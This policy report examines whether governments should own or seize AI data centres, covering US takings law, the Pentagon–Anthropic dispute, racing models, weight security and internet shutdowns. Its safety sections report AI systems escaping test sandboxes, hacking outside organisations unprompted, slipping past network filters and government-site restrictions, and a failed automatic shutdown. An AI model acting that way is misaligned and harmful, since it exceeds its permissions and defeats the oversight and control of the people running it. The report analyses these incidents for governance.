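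Public spending on data centres may create few jobs for local people. A $300 million American public investment in African data centres paid for 31.3 megawatts of capacity and created about 100 direct jobs, or one for every $3 million.

A state that owns both the data centre and the electricity company would have little financial reason to give its own site cheap power by charging households more. Electricity makes up only about 6% of the $9.6 billion annual cost above, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 6%. A public data centre could afford to pay full price for its power and to use a cooling system that needs very little water.

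## What can a government lawfully take, and what must it pay?

The US government can take almost any private property for public use if Congress has authorised it and the government pays the owner just compensation, which the Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires. But no current law clearly lets a president take over commercial data centres in peacetime. Existing emergency laws mainly let the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, pay companies to produce more, or control communications networks when war threatens. Seizing a data centre would therefore be slow and expensive, while refusing to buy from a company costs the government very little.

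### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can issue a priority order if he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence, which the Act defines to include energy and critical infrastructure. A company that wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison. The Act protects a company that complies from damages claims by other customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

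Commerce Department rules let a company turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. A cloud company already rents out computing time, so officials could probably order it to rent the army 10,000 chips and make other customers wait. They would find it much harder to use a priority order to make the company build a new data centre.

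The Act also lets the president pay companies to expand production, through purchases, loans and subsidies. The president must first determine that the product is essential to national defence and that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help. In April 2026 Trump used the Act for energy infrastructure, including the kind that supplies data centres. A determination like this lets officials offer money, which companies can decline, and takes nothing from anyone.

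Much of the money announced in October was for oil and gas. The Department of Energy promised up to $150 million for refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), and Roll Call reported support for a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York (*Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). Trump also formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a national defence risk (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

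Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The complaint seems fair, because the president decides whether the law's conditions are met and courts rarely second-guess that decision. The main limit on this power is how much money Congress provides.

A lesser-known part of the Defense Production Act lets competitors make agreements to cooperate without breaking competition law, if the president finds that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Trump made this finding for munitions in a memorandum of 11 June, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Cloud companies could use such an agreement to pool spare chips during a large cyberattack, but the government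 can't force any company to join.

The original Act also let the president requisition equipment and materials, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses an order for military goods, in return for fair payment. The 1948 law covers "articles or materials", so it might apply to a chip factory, but it probably does not cover computing time.

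### Communications networks in wartime

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a standing power to take over infrastructure. It lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control. For radio, which includes mobile masts and satellite links, the president can act after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. For wires, which include fibre and the landing stations of undersea cables, the president can act only if there is a war or threat of war involving the United States. Control of the wires must end no later than six months after the war or threat ends.

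Owners are entitled to just compensation. The president sets the amount. An owner who thinks it is too low gets 75% of it immediately and can sue for more.

The law defines wire communication to include facilities that support the transmission of messages, so it would probably cover a building where internet networks connect to each other. A data centre that trains AI models mostly moves data between its own chips, and counting that as communication would require a very broad reading of the law.

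Once Congress has granted a power like this, courts may do little to limit how a president uses it. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the state argued that it could still set local telephone rates during the federal takeover because Congress had preserved the states' ordinary regulatory powers. The Supreme Court held that Congress had given the president complete control, including over rates, and that judges couldn't examine whether he had abused his discretion. Opponents of a takeover have a better chance of limiting it while Congress is writing the law than in court afterwards.

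### Seizure without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the seizure was unlawful. No statute authorised it, and Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947. Two laws did allow some seizures, including the requisition power that lapsed in 1953, but the government admitted it hadn't met their conditions and called one of them too slow for the crisis.

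A president who seized data centres after an AI disaster would probably lose in the same way unless Congress authorised the seizure. But Congress can act quickly in a crisis, and the steel companies lost control of their mills for weeks before they won. In a similar period, the government could learn a lot about a company's chips and models.

Eminent domain is the ordinary peacetime power to take property for public use. A federal agency needs authority from Congress to acquire the property. It can then take land quickly by filing a declaration and depositing its own estimate of the price, and a court later settles the final amount. The public doesn't have to own or use the property afterwards. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take homes for a private development that the city expected to bring jobs, although many states have since restricted such takings.

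Power lines are likely to be the most common use of eminent domain in the AI boom. State laws usually let a utility company take strips of land once a state commission has approved a line, and federal regulators can approve some lines if the state refuses. The company pays the landowner for the strip and for any damage to the rest of the property. In Maryland, the energy company PSEG wants to build a 67-mile line, partly to meet demand from data centres in the region. In 2025 a federal judge let its surveyors enter land whose owners had kept them out.

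### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about how the Pentagon could use the company's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms.

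The Act would probably have let the Pentagon buy more of the Claude it was already using. It is less clear that the Pentagon could have used the Act to remove Anthropic's conditions, because a supplier can insist on its usual terms of sale. A version of Claude retrained to accept work it used to refuse might also count as a new product. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who used to work at a frontier AI company, argues that officials would struggle even to specify such a product, because the refusals are built into the model's weights. The government could have replied that the Act lets the president allocate services on any conditions he considers necessary.

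Courts never had to decide, because the Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps a supplier's products out of government systems. The designation treated Claude as too dangerous to use, although the earlier threat had treated it as essential to national defence.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026,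 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

A government could use the same kind of designation against a cloud company or a chip maker. Because a designation doesn't take anything the company owns, the government would be unlikely to owe compensation for lost sales. The California ruling suggests that a government can't blacklist a company for criticising it, but a lawful designation could still cost a company with many government customers enough money to make it give in.

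### Can the government own Intel shares?

The Trump administration got its Intel shares with the company's agreement. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts this with Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the steel companies opposed, but adds that some companies may have agreed to government stakes under duress.

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, argues that the deal giving the US government shares and warrants in Intel is void. According to his complaint, the CHIPS Act authorises grants and loan guarantees but not shares, and only Congress can make the government part-owner of a listed company. He also accuses Intel's directors of giving away stock for money the company was already due, and of benefiting personally from the government's promise to vote with them. He wants the court to cancel the shares and warrants.

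Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated better terms. The Justice Department, which is defending the Commerce Department, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). The Act does let the commerce secretary enter into "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. This wording is broad but doesn't mention shares. By contrast, when Congress rescued the banks in 2008, it explicitly told the Treasury to obtain warrants from companies it helped.

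Intel's consent is a good defence against the claim that the government took property without paying, unless a court finds that the company had no real choice. It is a weaker defence against the claim that Congress never authorised the stake, because a company can't give a government department powers that Congress has withheld.

The case is at an early stage. Paisner sued in a Delaware state court in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court on 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows that Intel, its directors and the government asked the judge to dismiss the case on 21 May. The judge is due to hear it on 10 December, according to Stan. He could dismiss it without deciding whether the stake is legal, for example by ruling that Paisner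 should first have asked the board to sue.

The disputed stake was worth nearly $25 billion at Intel's share price in late November. If Paisner won everything he asks for, the government would lose the shares, and Intel could argue that it should keep the grants because it was already owed them. Such a ruling could also threaten other government stakes funded with CHIPS Act money, such as the one planned in xLight.

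### The price of a data centre

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. For a 100-megawatt data centre, the owner would cite the site's estimated lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while the government would cite the cost of building another one, about $4.4 billion.

A government that takes property doesn't have to pay extra because its own urgent need has raised the price. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat, the Supreme Court excluded the increase in value caused by the government's wartime demand. If private demand has made chips scarce, however, the owner is owed the higher market price.

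Compensation also depends on the date at which the assets are valued. Chips that cost $3 billion would lose about $370 million in value in their first six months if performance per dollar improved by 30% a year.

Several parties may also have rights in the same site. In a hypothetical case, one company owns the building, a finance company owns the chips, and a cloud operator rents both. The operator's chip lease has three years left, at $100 million a year below the current market rent. Courts usually value the property as a whole and then divide the money among the parties, so the operator's compensation for losing the lease would come out of the finance company's share.

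| Claimant | Property taken | Compensation, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Land, building, power and cooling equipment | 1.4 |
| Finance company | Year-old chips that cost $3 billion, less the operator's share | 2.0 |
| Cloud operator | Three years of below-market rent | Up to 0.3 |
| Customers | Contracts for computing time | Probably nothing |
| Total | | 3.7 |

The customers would probably get nothing because of *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but the government requisitioned the steel company's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it. An AI developer that had reserved a year of computing time could lose it in the same way. But the developer would still own its model weights, which are probably a trade secret and so also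 protected as property by the Constitution. A government that wanted to keep the weights would have to pay for them separately.

The cloud operator might also lose its business without compensation. When the government takes land permanently, courts generally don't award compensation for lost profits, because they assume the owner can carry on elsewhere. That is a poor assumption if there are no spare chips or grid connections. But if the government takes over the business, including its customers, it has to pay for that as well, and might owe closer to $10 billion than $3.7 billion. A government that only wants the chips could save a lot of money by not taking over the business.

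Temporary control raises the question of who bears the losses. In 1943 the US government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and a government order required Pewee Coal to pay higher wages. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government owed the company $2,241 for the extra costs.

Four of the five judges in the majority thought the government should bear all the losses of a business it takes over, but the fifth thought it should bear only the losses its own orders caused. If the government controlled a data centre for a year and made it serve hospitals free, at a cost of $200 million, it would probably have to repay that sum. If the site was already losing $50 million a year, it is less clear who would cover those losses. The government would also owe the owner rent for the year, and perhaps compensation for customers who never came back.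 The Supreme Court awarded similar compensation in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), after the army had taken over a laundry for more than three years.

A government can't buy or seize the staff. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and courts won't order employees to stay with an employer. California, where many AI researchers work, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. In a plausible thought experiment, jhallard expects that staff at an AI developer under pressure would first work more slowly, and that senior researchers, who are often rich enough to leave, would then resign. The problem would be smaller at a data centre, which contractors could run.

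### Britain and foreign owners

Parliament can quickly nationalise a British company by passing a law. In April 2025 it passed a law in one day that let ministers direct British Steel's operations, though the Chinese owner kept title. Ministers can also block or reverse purchases of companies on national-security grounds. In a serious emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them requisition property "with or without compensation", but the regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Human-rights law requires a payment reasonably related to the property's value, but the payment can be below the market price. Shareholders in Northern Rock, a bank nationalised in 2008, got nothing because the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support. Shareholders in an AI company that depended on public loans could be treated the same way.

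Investment treaties give some foreign owners another defence. Most allow a state to expropriate a foreign investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, and with prompt and adequate compensation. They often also cover measures that take most of an investment's value but leave the owner with legal title, so Nexperia's Chinese owner could argue that Dutch restrictions amounted to expropriation. An investor can usually take its claim to international arbitrators instead of the state's own courts, but collecting the money can be difficult. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, but Russia refused. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with Britain, Germany, India or the United Arab Emirates, so an American cloud company whose data centre was seized in one of those countries might have to rely on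 local courts, pressure from Washington, or a claim through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the government concerned.

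## Would state ownership make advanced AI safer?

State ownership might make advanced AI safer by reducing racing between companies, protecting model weights from theft, giving the government the power to stop a dangerous training run, and letting officials see what developers are doing. Each benefit depends on how much compute the state owns and whether it also runs the AI project. No government has ever owned most of the compute behind frontier AI, so the evidence is mostly theory and analogy. The closest thing to a test is how private companies responded in 2026 when their own models broke through their restrictions.

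### Racing between companies

A developer that fears losing a race has a reason to cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

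Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own skill or any other team's. Suppose e and µ are both 1 and two teams have each chosen a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.5 to it, because its AI would work half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds one percentage point of risk, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal, so neither team wants to change.

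With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning. A team now loses 0.002 from the same cut and still gains 0.005, so all five keep cutting until their safety falls to 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 50% for two teams. In general, n teams settle at a safety level of s = µ/(en), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. A single team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution.

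The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to calculate the chance of disaster under three sets of assumptions.

| Number of teams | Full hostility (e = 1, µ = 1) | Half the hostility (e = 0.5, µ = 1) | Half the hostility, skill matters much more, and each team knows its own skill (e = 0.5, µ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0.5% |

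Halving the hostility between two teams removes the risk as completely as merging them would. When skill matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can make the race safer, because only unskilled teams take risks and the more teams there are, the less likely an unskilled one is to win.

The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has one finish line and one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months. It also leaves out regulators, customers and minor accidents that might serve as a warning. Still, it gives a clear reason to think that merging companies would help most when they are hostile to each other and can gain a lot of speed by neglecting safety.

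The most detailed analysis of such a merger is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), in which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar considered what would happen if the US government merged all the American AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to reduce racing between companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete with each other, and regulation could slow companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research and sell products that customers trust.

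The argument about customers has not held up very well. A critic later pointed out in a comment on the analysis that many people, the critic included, had switched to OpenAI's o3 and similar models because they were more capable, even though the models lied. In a reply, apparently one of the two authors agreed that this was a small point against relying on consumers, and added that other conversations had made them more worried about racing. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were better than six.

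Companies that want to slow down together also risk antitrust lawsuits. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. This helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A state that owned all the projects could slow them down without breaking competition law. But a state could also let the companies cooperate without owning them, as the Defense Production Act already allows in some circumstances.

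### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it and remove its safeguards. A single state project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and probably better access to the government's own security experts. One of the critics used invented numbers to illustrate the advantage of having fewer systems. In the example, a hacker has a 50% chance of breaking into a single central project. If there were three projects instead, the hacker might give each less attention, and the chance of breaking into each might fall to 33%, but the chance of breaking into at least one would still be 70%.

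Davidson and Hadshar reply that the important question is whether security is good enough, not whether a single project would make it the best possible. They expect the US government could protect two to five projects at level 4 and perhaps level 5 of a widely used security scale. Level 5, the highest, means protection against attacks that the most capable states treat as a top priority. The government could provide the protection itself or require companies to pay for it.

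A central project would also be a more attractive target. Rival states might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. It might employ more people than the companies it replaced combined. Davidson and Hadshar give the example of a government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with one project employing 1,000. The project would have one security system instead of three, but more than three times as many people who could leak secrets or turn out to be spies.

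They conclude that the weights would be harder to steal, but that more people would try, and would try harder. A central project would therefore probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states than China, which has the skill to steal the weights and would have an even stronger motive.

A single guarded site is also more practical for training a model than for serving it to the public. A developer with customers around the world normally keeps copies of a model's weights in many data centres. A state could keep its newest model at one site, but that site's capacity would limit how many people could use the model.

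The models themselves are now also a security problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills, for which the company had reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

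OpenAI later used its strongest models to test its own defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new paths to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are supposed to isolate a program from the rest of a computer. A state data centre would have to fix the same weaknesses. Governments have long run secret computers with no physical connection to the internet, and that experience would help, but a private owner can also build an offline site.

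### The power to stop

The owner of a data centre can refuse to start a training run, limit its size, or turn off the chips. These powers would be valuable if a developer was about to do something dangerous and didn't want to stop. But private developers can also stop voluntarily, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first slowdown on 18 August. The company slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

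OpenAI said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model was supposed to answer a question using only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

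Both pauses are evidence that a private company will sometimes stop valuable work for safety reasons. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to stop, and when it was safe to start again. Under its policy, it would "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that this commitment was voluntary, although EU law requires companies like OpenAI to have some such policy. In August, OpenAI let some of Astra's training continue under stricter security. It was also rewriting the policy at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

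Another company facing similar risks can also choose differently. Axios reports that Anthropic thought its guardrails already prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. TechSpot reports that by late September Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies accept shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before each step up. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, but it hasn't said exactly where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check. The same risk of losing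 ground exists in the racing model, where no team wants to be the only careful one.

A state owner could impose a limit on everyone who used its chips. A critic of Davidson and Hadshar argued that a single project would also be easier to pause, because fewer people would have to agree, and that its researchers could investigate a warning sign before continuing. Davidson and Hadshar accept the point about pausing, but worry that a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time.

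A government can also get the power to delay or halt AI projects without owning the infrastructure. The US government delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 without owning OpenAI or its data centres. Stopping training is harder than stopping a release, because a company can train a model in private but has to announce its release. Congress would probably need to pass a law giving officials clear power to halt a training run.

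A state that only owned the building where a model runs could cut the electricity, but it would not know that anything was wrong unless it could also see the monitoring alerts. In the September escape, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

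A cap on the size of training runs would be hard to design. Limiting the number of chips wouldn't be enough, because 10,000 chips can do roughly as much work in 300 days as 100,000 chips in 30. The cap would have to apply to total computation and get stricter as training became more efficient.

The largest difficulty is that the state can only turn off chips it owns or has legal power over. If a small state-owned cloud provider refused to train a dangerous model, the developer could go to Amazon or Microsoft. To stop a frontier developer through ownership alone, a government would have to own nearly all the large AI data centres within the developer's reach. A law that applied to every large data centre would cover the same chips without the government having to buy them.

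### Scrutiny and secrecy

A government that owned the data centres might learn about problems sooner. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. Officials with direct access to the logs wouldn't have had to wait for the company to tell them, though they would have needed enough skilled staff to notice the problem.

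A state that owned and ran the project would be regulating itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission withheld worrying test results from Congress even though it didn't own the commercial reactors it promoted and licensed. A state AI project would have a stronger reason to hide bad news, because admitting that its model was dangerous could delay a programme the government had promised would keep the country safe.

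Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secret development would leave the hardest safety problems to a small group inside the project. Outside researchers couldn't check the group's reasoning or suggest better methods, and the public wouldn't know enough to object. Kokotajlo was mainly worried about companies, but the argument applies even more strongly to a classified state project, because employees who reveal its secrets can go to prison.

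Events in 2026 support part of this argument. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of harm. Outsiders can find possible incidents that the developer hasn't disclosed, but they do so by studying what AI systems do in public. If a state kept its best models on a secret network, outsiders would have very little to study.

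Davidson and Hadshar argue that people at rival companies have the technical knowledge to recognise wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. If there is only one project, there may be nobody outside it who can tell whether its claims are true.

Security and scrutiny conflict to some extent, because tighter security lets fewer outsiders examine the system. In the racing model, knowing about skill can also increase the risk. If each of two fully hostile teams learns its own skill, the chance of disaster in the example rises from 50% to 67%. A government could reduce the conflict between security and scrutiny by publishing test results and accident reports while keeping the weights and training methods secret.

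Governments can oversee the safety of AI models without owning the companies that develop them. OpenAI has asked governments to create common transparency rules for developers, strengthen public bodies that test models before release, and support independent assessments. OpenAI has an interest in rules that leave it in private hands, but outside testers would at least not be judging their own project.

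### One project or several?

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that merging the American AI projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. They think the safety benefits are small, because regulation could handle most of the racing between companies and the government could protect several projects from theft. They stress that they are very uncertain. For example, good regulation might turn out to be impossible, or only a central project might be secure enough.

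They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, at less than 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many other estimates. People who think the risk is much higher may reasonably accept more concentration of power for even a modest improvement in safety.

One commenter thought the analysis had missed an important argument for having fewer projects. Each attempt to build AGI could produce a dangerous system, and one such system may be enough for a catastrophe because destroying things is easier than protecting them. If each project had an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophic AI, five projects would have a 23% chance of producing at least one, even if nobody was racing.

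The authors replied that having more projects also means more attempts to solve the problem. One careful company might discover how to make AI safe, show that the usual methods are dangerous, or prove that a safe product can also make money. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable discoveries to their competitors. One of the authors answered that a company could help without giving anything away, for example by using its own trustworthy AI to test other people's models. This author thought the benefit of one good company outweighed the danger from one bad company for now, but that this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

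More projects do seem to create more opportunities for disaster, as in the urn argument, but the calculation probably exaggerates the difference because the companies use similar methods and so don't fail independently. If a method is unsafe, a single state project that uses it may fail just as badly as five companies would.

Another critic said that centralising would slow progress a lot, and that this would be good because it would give researchers more time. Davidson and Hadshar had listed bureaucracy and reduced innovation as possible effects of a merger, but mainly as reasons why the United States might not extend its lead over China. One of them called the critic's position reasonable but disliked the idea of slowing everything down through incompetence, since safety work would suffer too. A merger might not slow progress anyway, because a project that combined the compute of five equal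 companies could do a training run five times as large.

Several commenters cared more about who would run the project. One expected the incoming Trump administration to appoint someone who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. Another thought planning for both possibilities was more useful than arguing about which was better, because the president and a few advisers would decide whether to centralise, while many more people could influence how it worked. Davidson and Hadshar similarly think the difference between a good and a bad version of either system matters more than the number of projects.

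The debate took place mostly in December 2024. One author wrote that there was basically no evidence yet that AI seeks power by default, and expected every project to do much more about it if strong evidence appeared. By August 2026, Altman was saying that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. OpenAI paused some training, Anthropic didn't, and the leading companies signed a joint letter about the pace of development. The companies' responses were less uniform than the author expected, but these events only partly test the prediction, because escaping from a test isn't the same as seeking power.

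In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that private companies develop AGI under rules set by their host government, with shares available to people and governments worldwide. He presents this as a more inclusive alternative to a national project, and one that could build on existing company law. It would spread the profits more widely and give more people a say. But wider share ownership wouldn't protect the model weights or stop a dangerous training run, so safety would still depend on the host government's rules.

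### The state as landlord

A government can own compute without running an AI project. It could build or buy data centres and rent them to several developers, with safety conditions in every lease. This would preserve some competition between developers while giving the state direct control over the chips.

If the state leased its chips to private developers, the power to stop a training run would be the safety power it best retained. The lease might require a developer to explain in writing, before each large run, why the run was safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* already argues that something like this should be compulsory for reinforcement learning on frontier models. The lease could also give the state copies of monitoring alerts and the right to turn off the chips. The government would have to include these rights from the beginning, because the tenant holds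 any control rights the lease does not assign for as long as it lasts. With such a lease, the state could act within minutes, while a regulator might need a court order if the company refused to cooperate.

Developers would still race, but a state that rented them chips could set a minimum level of safety. In the racing model's fully hostile case, five teams choose a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the state refused to rent chips to any team with a safety level below 0.8, the chance would fall to 20%. Reducing the number of teams from five to two would lower it only to 50%. But the example assumes that the state can measure safety accurately and that developers can't rent chips anywhere else, neither of which is true today.

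State ownership would only partly improve protection of the model weights. The state could guard the site, vet its staff and control its internet connections, but it would have less control over the developers' employees, who could still leak or steal the weights. If several developers shared one site, a single attack might expose all their models. The state could reduce this danger by giving each developer a separate network or building.

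Scrutiny would probably work better if the state leased data centres to several developers than if it ran a single project, since each developer could still criticise the others and publish its own research. But as landlord, the state would have a financial reason to be lenient. A one-gigawatt site costs about $9 billion a year in capital alone, so the state would lose about $270 million if all the chips there stood idle for 11 days, roughly the length of OpenAI's September pause. The officials who decide whether to stop a run should therefore work for a different agency from the one that collects the rent. Their agency could also enforce the same conditions in private data centres if Congress gave it the power to inspect them and shut down unsafe runs quickly.

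## How could a government misuse infrastructure it owns?

A government that owns networks can cut people off or watch their traffic, and one that owned most advanced compute could also decide who can use powerful AI. Evidence from elections, protests and wars suggests that owning an internet provider may make repression easier, but that governments without one can usually repress people anyway. The danger from compute is more speculative but could be much greater, because a ruler with enough AI might no longer need people who can refuse orders.

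### Internet shutdowns around elections

*Blocking the Bottleneck* (Freyburg and Garbe, 2018) examined 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2016 and found internet shutdowns at 10 of them. It counted any serious, deliberate disruption around polling day as a shutdown, including slow connections and blocks on services such as WhatsApp.

The study counted the state as an owner if it held at least 51% of any internet provider, however small. The rationale was that state providers often run cables that other companies depend on, as Camtel does in Cameroon.

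| Type of government | State majority-owns a provider? | Elections | Elections with a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Autocracy | No | 5 | 3 |
| Democracy | Yes | 14 | 0 |
| Democracy | No | 8 | 1 |

Gabon was the exception among the democracies, though other indexes class it as an autocracy. Freyburg and Garbe conclude that shutdowns are associated with ownership by an authoritarian state. All four shutdowns where no provider was majority state-owned happened during violent elections.

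Shutdowns were about as common in elections where the state owned a provider (30%) as in those where it didn't (31%). The only evidence that ownership matters comes from the 11 elections in autocracies, and even if ownership had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one observed there would appear by chance about 18% of the time. Two of the six shutdowns in the top row, in Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea, are also doubtful, because both governments block parts of the internet so often that it is hard to link a particular block to an election. Without those two, shutdowns accompanied four of the six autocratic elections with a state-owned provider and three of the five without one.

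Even a larger gap wouldn't prove that ownership causes shutdowns, because a ruler who wants to control information might both keep the telephone company state-owned and switch off the internet.

Private companies often cooperate too. In 2016, Uganda's government had no majority stake in any of the country's eight licensed providers, but the main ones blocked social media on polling day when the government told them to. Vodafone Uganda, whose owners were mostly British and Dutch, kept working. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that companies from established democracies are less willing to obey such orders because they face criticism at home. Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg (2025) argue in *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age* that investment from other autocracies lets autocratic rulers expand their networks and still use them for repression.

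Worldwide records from 2018 to 2021 provide slightly more evidence that state ownership matters. Among countries with state-owned providers, nationwide shutdowns were more common where those providers served more of the population. Accidental outages showed no such pattern, so poor network management probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

Shutdowns have since become more frequent. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Conflicts triggered 125 of the 2025 shutdowns, and protests triggered 64. Myanmar had 95 and India had 65. Two private companies, Jio and Airtel, serve most of India's mobile users, but the law lets officials order them to suspend service, so the government can shut down networks it doesn't own.

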